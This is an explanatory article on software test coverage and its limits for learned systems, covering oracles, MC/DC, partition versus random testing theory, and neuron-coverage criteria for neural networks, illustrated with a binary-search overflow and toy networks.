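# Test coverage and rare failures in high-dimensional learned systems

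## Background: tests, failures and coverage in ordinary software

Test coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. Software engineers usually compute it on source code. A tool lists the statements or branches of a program, records which ones run during the tests, and reports the percentage that ran. Since about 2017, researchers have built similar measures for neural networks, language models and AI agents, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

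Nobody can test a high-dimensional learned system on every input. A small grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256^784 forms, a number with almost 1,900 digits, and a photograph or a long text prompt can take far more. Any real test suite covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a failure may be so rare that thousands of tests miss it. Testers therefore have to decide which inputs to try and what they can infer about untested inputs from the tests that pass. Both problems are older than neural networks, and the vocabulary for them comes from ordinary software.

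### Oracles, faults, failures and failure rates

Take two small systems. One is an image classifier, a neural network that receives a picture of a handwritten digit and outputs a label from 0 to 9. The other is binary search, a routine that looks up a number in a sorted list by checking the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the number:

```
find(list, key):
    lo = 0
    hi = length(list) - 1
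    while lo <= hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) / 2       (rounded down)
        if list[mid] < key:       lo = mid + 1
        else if list[mid] > key:  hi = mid - 1
        else:                     return mid
    return -1                     (key is absent)
```

A *test suite* is the set of inputs on which someone runs a system, with a way of judging each output. For the search, one test might be the list [1, 3, 5] and the key 3, with position 1 as the right answer (positions count from 0). The *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary one, the "ground truth", which always gives the right verdict. Few oracles are both sound, meaning that everything they accept is right, and complete, meaning that they accept everything that is right.

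The search has a simple oracle, a second routine that walks through the list one element at a time, which is slow but hard to get wrong. The classifier has no such routine, so somebody has to look at the picture and write down the digit. Barr and colleagues treat the human judge as the last resort for such cases. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, tried to avoid this labour by running several networks built for the same task on the same input and treating a disagreement as a sign that at least one of them was wrong. The method misses every input on which all the networks make the same mistake. Even for ordinary code, *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) still counts oracle construction among the most persistent and costly parts of unit testing. It also reports that models trained to act as oracles can have good overall accuracy but be weak at recognising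 the failing cases in unfamiliar projects.

A *failure* is a wrong or unacceptable output on a particular input. A *fault* is the defect that causes failures. The search above contains a real fault, which Bloch (2006) found in his own code for the standard Java library and described in *Extra, Extra*. Java stores the positions lo and hi as 32-bit integers, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. If lo + hi exceeds that, the sum wraps round to a negative number, and the program crashes when it tries to read an element at a negative position. This can happen once a list has roughly a billion elements. The fault was in the library for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. The same fault had gone unnoticed for two decades in a textbook version, even though the textbook's author had proved the code correct and tested it.

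For the classifier, a failure is just as easy to see (a 4 is read as a 9), but the fault is harder to identify. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) counts flaws in the algorithm, the model's design and its data as faults. However, a classifier can fail even when every line of code is correct, and *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a misclassification does not by itself imply a bug, since no trained network guarantees complete accuracy. Counting failures is also a poor way to count faults. If the training data held few 4s with a closed top, that one gap may cause a hundred misread 4s of that shape. *DeepGD* (2023) therefore groups mispredicted inputs by similarity and treats each group as one fault. This is a sensible estimate, but nobody can observe the fault directly, as Bloch could with his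 faulty line of code.

How much a fault matters depends on what users do. The *operational distribution* gives the probability of each input in actual use, and the *failure rate*, written θ, is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution causes a failure. Suppose that one call in a million to a search service concerns a list of 1.5 billion elements, that callers ask for every position equally often, and that all other lists are short. On the long list, a search in the lower half works, but a search in the upper half sets lo to about 750 million while hi stays near 1.5 billion, and their sum overflows at the second step. So θ is one millionth times one half, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. The same code has a θ of zero on a telephone's contact list. Bloch remarks that lists of this size were inconceivable in the 1980s and common at companies like Google by 2006, so the failure rate had risen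 while the code stayed the same. Likewise, if the classifier misreads 200 of 10,000 test pictures, 0.02 is an estimate of θ for handwriting like that in the test pictures, and θ may be quite different for children's handwriting.

### Statement, branch and MC/DC coverage

A tester would most like to know how many faults the suite has missed, but counting them would require a list of all the faults. According to Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, the main attraction of coverage is that a tester can compute it without such a list, even when every test passes, which is when it is hardest to tell whether the program is good or the suite is weak.

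A *coverage criterion* is a rule that specifies what the tests must exercise. The common criteria for code differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise decisions. For example, a burglar alarm's siren should sound if (A and B) or C, where A means that a sensor detects motion, B that the owner has armed the system, and C that someone is pressing the panic button.

*Statement coverage* requires every statement to run at least once. If the program has no "else" part, a single test that sounds the siren is enough. *Branch coverage*, which aviation engineers call decision coverage, requires every decision to come out both true and false, so it takes two tests. *Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, goes inside the decision. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, written at NASA for aviation software, distinguish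 the decision (the whole expression) from its conditions (here A, B and C). MC/DC requires branch coverage, requires each condition to take both values, and requires for each condition a demonstration that it can change the outcome on its own. In the strict form, that means a pair of tests in which only this condition differs and the outcome differs too. For n separate conditions the minimum is in general n + 1 tests, so the alarm needs four:

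| Test | A: motion | B: armed | C: panic | Siren | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | sounds | statement, branch, MC/DC |
| 2 | false | true | false | silent | branch, MC/DC |
| 3 | true | false | false | silent | MC/DC |
| 4 | false | true | true | sounds | MC/DC |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 2 and 4 only in C. Together they can catch faults that the weaker criteria miss. A program that sounded the siren on any motion, ignoring the arming switch and the panic button, would pass tests 1 and 2 with full branch coverage but fail tests 3 and 4.

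Suppose the programmer instead wrote "(A or C) and B". This program passes all four tests, and they give it full MC/DC, but its panic button does nothing when the system is disarmed. A tester who had chosen motion, disarmed, panic as the fourth test would still have had full MC/DC and would have caught this mistake, but would have missed the opposite one, "A and (B or C)", in which the panic button works only if something is moving. Three conditions have eight combinations, and four tests check only four of them. The result for each of the other four can be either true or false, so 2⁴ = 16 different logical functions agree on the four tests.

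Running all 2ⁿ combinations would close the gap, and three conditions need only eight tests. But Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of five airborne systems in which two expressions had 36 conditions or more. For 36 conditions, running every combination at a hundred tests per second would take almost 22 years. MC/DC is a compromise that needs 37 tests, and US aviation authorities ask for it in the most critical airborne software.

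Tests can satisfy all three criteria and still miss a wrong number inside a condition. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a requirement to check whether x ≤ 5000. One test at −30,000 and one at 30,000 make the condition true and false, which is all MC/DC requires, but a program with 500 typed instead of 5000 passes both. They recommend tests just below, at and just above the limit, for engineering reasons that coverage figures don't reflect.

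Tests with full coverage also miss the fault in the binary search, which experts overlooked. One test searches the list [1, 3, 5] for 4. The middle element, 3, is too small, so lo moves up; the next one, 5, is too large, so hi moves down; the loop ends and the program correctly returns −1. A second test searches the same list for 3 and finds it at once. Together the two tests run every statement and take each of the three decisions both ways. Branch coverage is 100%, and so is MC/DC, because every decision has only one condition. Both tests pass, but the program still crashes when it searches for a value in the upper half of a list of 1.5 billion elements.

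The usual repair replaces the faulty expression with lo + (hi − lo) / 2. This leaves the branches unchanged, so the same two tests give 100% coverage both before and after the repair. The fault depends on the size of a sum, which none of the criteria above measure.

### Finding failures and gaining confidence

A tester who suspected an overflow would have tried a huge list straight away, while one who replayed a thousand ordinary calls would almost certainly have seen no failure. Both are reasonable ways to test. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, argue that people test for two purposes, to find failures and to gain confidence that a program will work in daily use, and that each purpose needs its own inputs.

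Peculiar inputs are best for finding failures: an empty list, a list with one element, a key smaller than everything in the list, the longest list that fits in memory. To give confidence in the program, the inputs have to follow the operational distribution, since only then does the share of tests that fail estimate the share of calls that will fail for users. With θ at 5 × 10⁻⁷, a thousand calls drawn from the service's real traffic have about one chance in two thousand of including a failure. Such a sample is very unlikely to reveal the overflow, but it fairly reflects how rarely callers encounter it. If one of ten peculiar lists crashes the program, the tests have revealed the fault, but the one-in-ten failure rate is not an estimate of θ.

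Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, later named the two activities debug testing and operational testing. They are easy to confuse because programmers repair each fault that a debugging suite exposes, so all its tests pass by the time the program is released. Hamlet and Taylor consider a release test built from old debugging tests particularly untrustworthy. Its inputs were chosen to find faults that have since been repaired. They do not resemble daily use and may not expose the faults that remain.

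They admit that their ideal is hard to put into practice. A representative sample requires a known operational distribution, and a new product has no traffic to sample. Confidence in a low failure rate also requires so many tests that an automatic oracle is essential. They recommend random testing as a theoretical standard for judging other methods, but not as everyday practice except in special cases. Bertolino and Strigini note in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that only an exhaustive suite could prove the absence of faults.

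### What changes when the system is learned

A neural network is made of layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common choice, ReLU, keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. With ReLU and weights 2 and −4, the inputs 3 and 1 give a sum of 2 and an activation of 2, while the inputs 1 and 1 give a sum of −2 and an activation of 0. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. In the digit classifier, the last layer has ten neurons, and the program reports the digit whose neuron has the highest activation. Training adjusts the weights until the answers on the training pictures are mostly right.

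The code that does this is short and takes the same steps for every picture: multiply, add, apply the function, and go on to the next layer. Pei and colleagues measured coverage in fifteen networks for tasks ranging from digit recognition to steering a car and detecting malware. Ten random inputs were enough to execute every line of each network's Python code. The same ten inputs drove at most about a third of the neurons in any network above a fixed activation threshold, and less than 2% in the large image classifiers.

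If all the weights of the digit classifier were set to zero, it would give the same ten activations for every picture and be useless. Yet running it on any picture would still execute every line, so code coverage would still be 100%. Only the weights distinguish the good classifier from the useless one, and code coverage does not depend on them. Code coverage is as useful as ever for the ordinary software around a network, such as the routine that resizes the pictures, where a programmer can make the usual mistakes.

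A language model's output usually depends on chance as well as on the input. Most language models are transformers, networks that take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every token that might come next. A program usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and repeats. The same prompt can therefore succeed on one run and fail on the next. If a model answers a certain question wrongly 1% of the time, the probability that it answers correctly twenty times in a row is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For such a system, θ averages over both the random choice of inputs and the random draws of tokens.

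An agent is a language model run by a program that treats some of the model's output as commands, such as searching the web, running code or sending a message. The program carries out each command and adds the result to the model's input, so the input at the tenth step depends on the previous nine steps. A test therefore has to specify the whole starting situation, including files, tools and permissions, and the oracle has to check the agent's actions along the way as well as its final answer.

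Testers can also make learned systems fail surprisingly easily by using *adversarial examples*, which are inputs deliberately altered, often only slightly, so that the system fails on them. For images, the tester usually starts from a picture x that the network labels correctly and looks for a picture x′ within a small distance of x that it labels differently. If no human can see the change, the original label is still right and can serve as the oracle, so nobody has to check it. Pei and colleagues point out that once the changes are large enough to see, someone has to inspect the pictures again, or another oracle has to replace that person. Visible changes can still matter. When Pei and colleagues slightly darkened a road scene, a steering network that had correctly turned left turned right, towards the guardrail.

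Building adversarial examples is a way to search for failures. A tester may be able to build one from nearly every picture given to a classifier that sorts mail, but the classifier may still have a low θ on the mail itself, because ordinary handwriting does not contain computed changes to its pixels. This holds only while no user has a reason to compute such changes. Spam filters and malware detectors have users with a reason from the first day, so altered inputs are part of their operational distribution.

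## Why one test might stand for many inputs, and when it cannot

Every coverage criterion depends on an assumption about untested inputs. For example, a tester who has run one input through a branch moves on to the next branch. That makes sense only if the other inputs that take the first branch would have behaved the same way.

The theory of partition testing states this assumption precisely. A *partition* divides all possible inputs into non-overlapping *cells*, and the tester tries one or more inputs from each. Hamlet and Taylor call a cell *homogeneous* if all its inputs cause failures or none do. One test is enough for a homogeneous cell, since every other input would give the same result. In a mixed cell, a test can pass even though other inputs in the cell would fail.

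Branches do not partition the inputs, because one input usually takes several branches. Hamlet and Taylor solve this by making each overlap a separate cell. For example, inputs that run statement A, statement B or both fall into the cells "A only", "B only" and "both". With n coverage units, there can be up to 2ⁿ such cells.

In the binary search, a branch can be a poor choice of cell. A search for 4 in the list [1, 3, 5] and a search in the upper half of a list of 1.5 billion elements both make the program move lo upwards, but the first works and the second crashes. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* points out that the inputs belonging to one branch may span many homogeneous cells. The searches can be divided into two homogeneous cells, one for those in which lo + hi exceeds the largest 32-bit integer at some step and one for the rest, but a tester could draw that line only after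 learning of the overflow. Hamlet and Taylor compare such partitions to a cartoonist's scheme for archery, in which the archer shoots first and paints the target where the arrow lands.

### Reliable and valid criteria

In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra claimed that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Goodenough and Gerhart replied in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) with a theorem about when testing can show their absence. It depends on two properties of a criterion, which Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, restates in logical notation. Say that a test suite succeeds if the program gives the right output on every input in it. Then, for a given program:

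- A criterion is *reliable* if the suites that satisfy it either all succeed or all fail.
- A criterion is *valid* if, whenever the program fails on some input, at least one suite that satisfies the criterion fails.

If a criterion is both reliable and valid, a single successful suite that satisfies it proves the program correct. Reliability guarantees that when one such suite succeeds, all the others do too. A failure anywhere in the program would contradict this, because at least one suite satisfying a valid criterion would then fail.

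Either property alone is easy to get. The criterion "run exactly the search for 4 in [1, 3, 5]" is reliable, because only one suite satisfies it, but not valid, because that suite succeeds and the program still has a fault. The criterion "run any one search" is valid, because a search that crashes would satisfy it, but not reliable. Branch coverage of the search is also valid but unreliable, because a suite with full coverage may include the huge list or leave it out.

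Zhu, Hall and May trace the history of this idea in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*. Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid in general. Weyuker and Ostrand observed in 1980 that, for any given program, every criterion is at least one of the two. If a criterion is not valid, the program has a failure but every suite that satisfies the criterion succeeds, which makes the criterion reliable. A tester therefore learns little from knowing only that a criterion is reliable, or only that it is valid. Researchers turned to criteria that testers can apply in practice, but Zhu and colleagues concede that the exact relation between any of these and the correctness of the tested program remains unclear.

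### Perfect cells amount to a proof

In principle, dividing the inputs into finer cells can make every cell homogeneous. In Hamlet and Taylor's construction, the tester groups the inputs by the answer the program gives, groups them again by the answer it should give, and intersects the two groupings. Their example is a program that classifies triangles, but the same construction works for the digit classifier. Its ten right answers and ten possible outputs make 100 cells. All 100 are homogeneous, because every input passes in the ten cells where the two answers match, such as "is a 4, read as a 4", and every input fails in the other ninety, such as "is a 4, read as a 9".

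These cells do not help a tester choose tests. Hamlet and Taylor describe the partition as "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing". The classifier is correct exactly when the ninety failing cells are empty, and to pick a test from one of them, a tester needs a picture that the classifier misreads, which is what the testing was supposed to find. Ten thousand correctly read pictures all fall in the ten passing cells, so they do not show that the other ninety are empty. Showing that would take a proof about all pictures, which would make the tests unnecessary.

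If a cell contains both passing and failing inputs, finding a failing one may be as hard as finding it in the whole input space. If the tester knows that every cell is homogeneous, passing one test in each effectively proves the program correct. In practice, testers assume homogeneity. Bougé calls this assumption a *uniformity hypothesis*, a postulate about the program and its specification that the tests do not establish. Coverage without failures supports conclusions about untested inputs only to the extent that someone can defend this hypothesis.

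### One test per cell against random tests

Mixed cells might still be useful if spreading tests across them finds failures more often than picking inputs at random. Basic probability is enough to compare the two methods.

Draw n inputs independently from the operational distribution. Each passes with probability 1 − θ, so all of them pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ, and the chance of seeing at least one failure is

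P(random) = 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

Now divide the inputs into K cells, so that an ordinary input is equally likely to fall in each, and let θᵢ be the failure rate inside cell i. The average of the θᵢ is θ. With one test in each cell, drawn at random inside it, the chance of at least one failure is

P(partition) = 1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)…(1 − θ_K).

The comparison is fair when n = K. If all the θᵢ are equal, the two formulas then agree. If they differ, the product is smaller, because numbers with a fixed average have their largest product when they are all equal. So in this set-up a partition never lowers the chance of finding a failure. It helps most when one cell contains all the failures. That cell has a failure rate of Kθ, the others have zero, and P(partition) is Kθ.

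If inputs are divided into 50 equally likely cells and all failures fall in one cell, an overall failure rate of 0.01 means that half the inputs in that cell fail. Testing one random input from each cell therefore has a 0.50 chance of finding a failure, while 50 tests drawn at random from all inputs have a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395. Random testing is still 0.79 times as effective, even with every failure gathered in one cell, and it reaches the same 0.50 chance with 69 tests.

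The advantage depends on the product Kθ, as the same calculation shows for other failure rates, still with 50 cells and all the failures in one of them:

| Failure rate θ | Kθ | 50 tests, one per cell | 50 random tests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.636 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.395 | 0.79 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.0488 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.00499 | 1.00 |

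When θ is far below 1/K, the random formula is close to Kθ − K²θ²/2, so the ratio is about 1 − Kθ/2 and the difference is negligible. The partition helps only by preventing more than one test from finding a failure, and when failures are this rare, two of the fifty random tests would hardly ever both find one. A partition of this kind needs roughly 1/θ cells to make a noticeable difference. For the binary search, where θ is 5 × 10⁻⁷, it would need about two million cells.

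The best case for partition testing is Kθ = 1, where one cell fails on every input and the partition test is certain to find it. K random tests find it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)ᴷ. As K grows, the probability that they all miss the bad cell, (1 − 1/K)ᴷ, approaches 1/e, or about 0.37. Hamlet and Taylor thus arrive at a limit of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, for random testing. Under these assumptions, a tester who ignores the cells never has a lower chance than that of finding the failure.

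### What the simulations found

Real partitions have cells of unequal size, and failures may occur in several of them. By the early 1980s, textbooks disagreed about how much this mattered. One classic called random testing "probably the poorest" way to choose tests, while another recommended it for the final test of a program (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001, *Proportional sampling strategy*). Duran and Ntafos tried to settle the question by simulation in 1984.

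Duran and Ntafos simulated programs with 25 or 50 cells. The share of ordinary inputs that fell in each cell varied at random. Each cell had a 2% chance of being almost entirely bad, with a failure rate above 0.98, and otherwise had a failure rate below 0.049. They chose these numbers to favour partition testing, since most cells were close to homogeneous. Yet with equal numbers of tests, random and partition testing did almost equally well. It took 32 random tests to match 25 tests placed one per cell, and 100 random tests did better than 50 placed one per cell. They concluded that random testing may often be the better choice, because defining cells takes effort.

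Zhu and colleagues object that the choice of failure rates looks arbitrary. Hamlet and Taylor, who found the result hard to believe, changed those rates one after another. Some of their results, for the chance of finding at least one failure, are these:

| Simulated program | One test per cell | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of cells almost entirely bad (as in Duran and Ntafos) | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 30% of cells almost entirely bad | 1.0 | 1.0 |
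| Cells far from homogeneous: bad ones fail at least 80% of the time, good ones up to 20% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Cells nearly homogeneous: at least 99% and up to 1% | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Bad cells receive fewer of the ordinary inputs | 0.71 | 0.48 |

In the original model, partition testing always did better than random testing, but usually not by much. Making the cells more homogeneous helped it, though less than the theory of perfect cells would suggest. Even with nearly homogeneous cells, random testing found a failure about 70% as often as partition testing. The last row comes from a different model, in which ordinary inputs seldom reach the cells with high failure rates. The gap was wider there because a random sample rarely includes inputs that make the program fail.

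Hamlet and Taylor explored this with 24 "hidden" cells and one exposed cell, holding the overall failure rate constant. If each hidden cell had at least a 1% chance of being completely bad, one test per cell was clearly better than random testing. If the chance was only 0.1%, random testing was significantly better, because one test per cell put 24 of the 25 tests in cells that almost never contained failures. Homogeneity again mattered less than expected. Widening the range of the bad cells' failure rates from 0.9–1 to 0.2–1 reduced the partition's effectiveness by at most 22%.

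Hamlet and Taylor conclude that partitions help by directing extra tests to regions where failures are likely. A few cells with failure rates well above average help more than many cells with ordinary rates. This is a problem for most coverage criteria, which treat every unit alike. For example, a criterion may require one test for each branch, whether the branch is in a routine that has worked for years or in one rewritten last night. Hamlet and Taylor instead propose "suspicion testing", with extra tests for routines that have failed before, that changed late in the design, that the least experienced programmer wrote, or that make their designer uneasy. For the digit classifier, digit shapes that were scarce in the training data are obvious candidates for extra tests.

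Partitions are even worse for gaining confidence in a second model, in which the tester wants assurance that the program has no failures at all, including those users would rarely meet. Suppose there are 20 cells and the tester will accept a probability of 0.001 that a failure is hidden somewhere. Each cell must then meet a target of about 0.00005, and tests in one cell do not count toward the others. The tester now has twenty harder problems instead of one, which Hamlet and Taylor call "divide and founder". They admit that this model is the more questionable of the two, partly because it treats tests as independent samples of everything the program can do, and it is unclear how a tester could arrange that.

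### When a partition is sure to help

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, used algebra instead of simulation. Most of their conditions depend on failure rates that are unknown before testing, but Chen and colleagues single out one that does not. If all cells have the same size and receive the same number of tests, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are. This is the result derived above for equally likely cells.

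When the cells are unequal in size, partition testing can do much worse than random testing. Suppose one large cell holds 99% of the inputs, 49 small cells share the remaining 1%, each cell gets one test, and the overall failure rate θ is 0.01. If all the failures are in the large cell, only one of the 50 tests can find one, and its chance of doing so is about 0.01. Fifty random tests have a 0.395 chance of finding a failure, almost forty times as high. If the failures instead fill the 49 small cells, partition testing is certain to find one, while the chance for random testing is still 0.395.

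Chen and colleagues generalise the safe condition by showing that partition testing is never worse than random testing, for any program, if the number of tests in each cell is proportional to the cell's size. They also report a proof that no other allocation has this guarantee. In the lopsided example, the large cell would get 99 tests for every one test in all the small cells combined. In one experiment on published programs with planted errors, a form of proportional sampling improved on random testing by only about 7.5% on average and 27% at best. Chen and colleagues call the strategy conservative and deny that it is optimal, so testers who know where failures are likely should use that knowledge.

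Gutjahr (1999) objects to these comparisons because a tester does not know the failure rates. If one treats the rates as uncertain, partition testing compares more favourably with random testing than the earlier studies suggested. In the lopsided partition, for example, suppose that each of the 50 cells, large or small, independently has a 1% chance that every input in it fails. One test per cell then finds a failure with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.395. Random testing finds one with a probability of only about 0.015, because nearly all its tests fall in the large cell and repeat one another.

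Gutjahr's argument is a strong defence of coverage if the tester has reason to think that a small cell is as likely to be faulty as a large one. That is plausible when the cells are separate features of a program, since someone had to write each one, but less plausible when the tester makes them by dividing up a range of numbers. In this example, the failures that the partition finds are mostly in the 1% of inputs that users seldom send, so partitioning helps with debugging rather than with estimating θ.

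Hamlet and Taylor criticize partitions but defend them as the only way to attack catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that ordinary use reveals them too late. They suggest deriving the cells from a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. This method works only for accidents that somebody has thought of. In the binary search example, someone who worries about very long lists can make them a cell. Half the searches in lists of 1.5 billion elements crash, so four tests from that cell have a 94% chance of revealing the fault. Random calls drawn from the service's traffic would need about 5.5 million tests for the same chance.

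### Counting cells in high dimension

So far, the tester could run a test in every cell. That is impossible for a system with many inputs. If we divide each of the digit classifier's 784 pixels into just two bins, dark and light, every combination of bins is a cell, which makes 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. A suite of 10,000 pictures reaches at most 10⁴ of them. Even a machine that had run a billion tests every second since the beginning of the universe would have reached fewer than 10²⁷, so its coverage would be zero to more than two hundred decimal places.

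The cells are also very coarse. Each allows 128 shades for every pixel and so contains about 10¹⁶⁵² different pictures, and nothing guarantees that the classifier labels them all correctly. Finer bins would make each cell more uniform but multiply the number of cells, and coarser bins would do the reverse. Practical coverage measures therefore use only a few features of the input, or cover a few at a time, and each cell still mixes inputs that the classifier may handle differently.

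Random testing avoids this difficulty because the formula 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ depends on the failure rate and the number of tests, but not on the number of dimensions. A sample of 10,000 pictures gives as much information about θ for a system with a million inputs as for one with two, provided that the sample follows the operational distribution. Uniform sampling, which Chen and colleagues use in their analysis, would not work here. Almost every grid of random shades looks like television static, so the test suite would contain no digits. The size of a cell therefore has to mean its share of the pictures that people actually send.

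Adversarial examples show how thoroughly cells can be mixed. Suppose, as a simplification, that the classifier chooses between a 4 and a 9 using a single weighted sum of the 784 pixels, with shades scaled from 0 to 1, and reports a 4 when the sum is positive. Each weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and the sum for one picture of a 4 is 1. Every pixel is then changed by 0.02, about five shades out of 256, in the direction that lowers the sum. (This ignores that a completely black pixel cannot get blacker.) Each change lowers the sum by only 0.002, but all 784 together lower it by about 1.57. The sum is now negative, so the classifier reports a 9, although the picture looks the same.

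If the 784 changes go up or down at random instead, they mostly cancel. The sum typically moves by √784 × 0.002, about 0.06, and the probability that it falls by 1 or more is below 10⁻⁶⁹. Random sampling around the passing picture would therefore almost never find the failing ones, although they lie right next to it. The cell around this picture has a failure rate of almost zero, but it is not homogeneous, and someone who computes the right changes can find the exceptions at once. Small changes can add up in the same way across the many inputs of a real network, even though it is not a single weighted sum.

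### Smooth functions and low-dimensional data

One reply is that learned functions are smooth, so a small change in the input can change the output only by a limited amount. We can therefore infer something about nearby inputs from a passing test. In the example, changing every pixel by at most three shades moves the sum by at most 0.92. That is less than 1, so no such change can alter the answer, though a change of four shades might. One test thus establishes a small homogeneous cell around the picture, provided that the right answer is the same throughout.

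These cells are too small to cover all pictures in practice. Each cell extends about three shades in each direction, which divides each pixel's scale into some forty bins, so covering all pictures would take around 40⁷⁸⁴ cells, or 10¹²⁵⁶. A smoother function, or one with a wider margin between its answers, would allow larger cells, but the number needed would still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

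Smoothness describes how a system's output changes with its input, but failure also depends on the correct answer. A classifier's output may change gradually from one picture to the next while it misreads every 4 with a closed top. For text, a small change is hard even to define. Inserting "not" into a question adds one token and may reverse the correct answer.

The other reply is that real data occupy far fewer dimensions than the raw count suggests. A system that reads handwritten addresses, for example, won't be given images of television static. Handwritten digits differ in slant, thickness, size, the shape of their loops and perhaps a few other ways. If ten numbers were enough to describe them, dividing the range of each number into two bins would make 1,024 cells, and a suite of 10,000 images could put several tests in most of them.

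This is the best argument for coverage in high dimension, and it removes most of the 10²³⁶ cells from consideration. But with only two bins per feature, open and closed 4s may share a cell, and a passing test on one is weak evidence about the other. If each of the ten features needed forty bins, as the pixels did above, there would be about 10¹⁶ cells, still far more than anybody can test. Somebody also has to choose or learn the ten features, and one that is left out, such as the colour of the paper, may be the one that separates failures from successes.

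The reply also applies only to inputs that resemble the data. The computed change that turned a 4 into a 9 followed the signs of 784 weights, a pattern that pen strokes never produce. The change moved the image out of the region where handwriting lies, so a suite with a test in every cell of that region would still not include the altered image. Spammers have every reason to look for inputs unlike the data, and a partition of last year's messages has no cell for the new kinds of message they will try.

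## Coverage measured inside the network

Cells based on a few meaningful features would be much easier to cover than cells based on pixels, and the neurons of a trained network are candidates for such features. Training tunes them to distinctions that help with the task, so one neuron in the digit classifier may respond to closed loops and another to slanted strokes. Since 2017, researchers have proposed more than a dozen criteria that measure coverage by neuron activations.

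Most of them can be worked out by hand on a toy network with three neurons. It reads two numbers, u and v, the amounts of ink in the upper and lower halves of a picture, and decides whether the upper half has more. Neurons A and B form the first layer and C the second:

A = ReLU(2u − v)
B = ReLU(2v − u)
C = ReLU(A/2 − B/2)

The answer is "upper" if C is above zero and "not upper" otherwise. Here are three test pictures:

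| Picture | u | v | A | B | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 3 | upper |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 | not upper |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 | upper |

The zeros come from negative sums. In picture 2, for example, the sums for A and C are −1 and −4. All three answers are right.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced *neuron coverage* in 2017. A test suite covers a neuron if at least one test drives its activation above a chosen threshold, and

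neuron coverage = neurons covered / all neurons.

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes neuron coverage as a counterpart of statement coverage. A neuron counts as covered when its activation exceeds a threshold, just as a statement counts as covered when it runs.

With a threshold of 0, picture 1 alone covers all three neurons, since its activations are 7, 1 and 3. One test therefore gives 100% coverage, although no test has had "not upper" as its correct answer. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) makes the same criticism about real networks, where a few training inputs can be enough for full neuron coverage.

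A higher threshold makes the criterion harder to satisfy. Together, the three pictures cover every neuron at a threshold of 2, only neurons A and B at 6, only A at 9, and none at 12. Coverage in real networks also depends strongly on the threshold. When Usman and colleagues ran 10,000 test digits through LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, neuron coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0, 62% at 0.2, 31% at 0.5 and 24% at 0.75.

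There seems to be no way to pick the right threshold, because the scale of an activation is partly arbitrary. Suppose we double the two weights leading into B and halve the weight from B to C. B's activations become 2, 16 and 0, but C's activations and the network's answers stay the same for every possible picture. At a threshold of 9, the three pictures now cover two neurons instead of one. So two networks that compute the same function can have different neuron coverage on the same tests.

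A deeper problem with the analogy to statements is that a neuron below the threshold can still affect the answer, as Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) point out in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. With a threshold of 6, picture 1 does not cover C, yet C's activation of 3 makes the network answer "upper". By contrast, a statement that doesn't run has no effect on that run's output, so a test that skips a faulty statement cannot reveal the fault. Usman and colleagues add that every test exercises almost every neuron, and that the network behaves differently between tests because the neurons' values differ.

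### Sections, extremes and the most active neurons

A coverage criterion can require tests to produce a range of activation values. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) first runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron. The range between them is the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it is the corner-case region.

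*k-multisection neuron coverage* divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = sections reached / (k × number of neurons).

Suppose that the activations of all three toy neurons ranged from 0 to 8 in training, and let k be 4, so that each section is 2 wide:

| Neuron | Activations | Sections reached | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
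| A | 7, 0, 10 | 0–2, 6–8 | 2 of 4 |
| B | 1, 8, 0 | 0–2, 6–8 | 2 of 4 |
| C | 3, 0, 5 | 0–2, 2–4, 4–6 | 3 of 4 |

The value 10 lies outside A's range, so it covers no section. Together the pictures cover 7 of 12 sections, or 58%. The same pictures would give 100% with k = 2 and 33% with k = 8.

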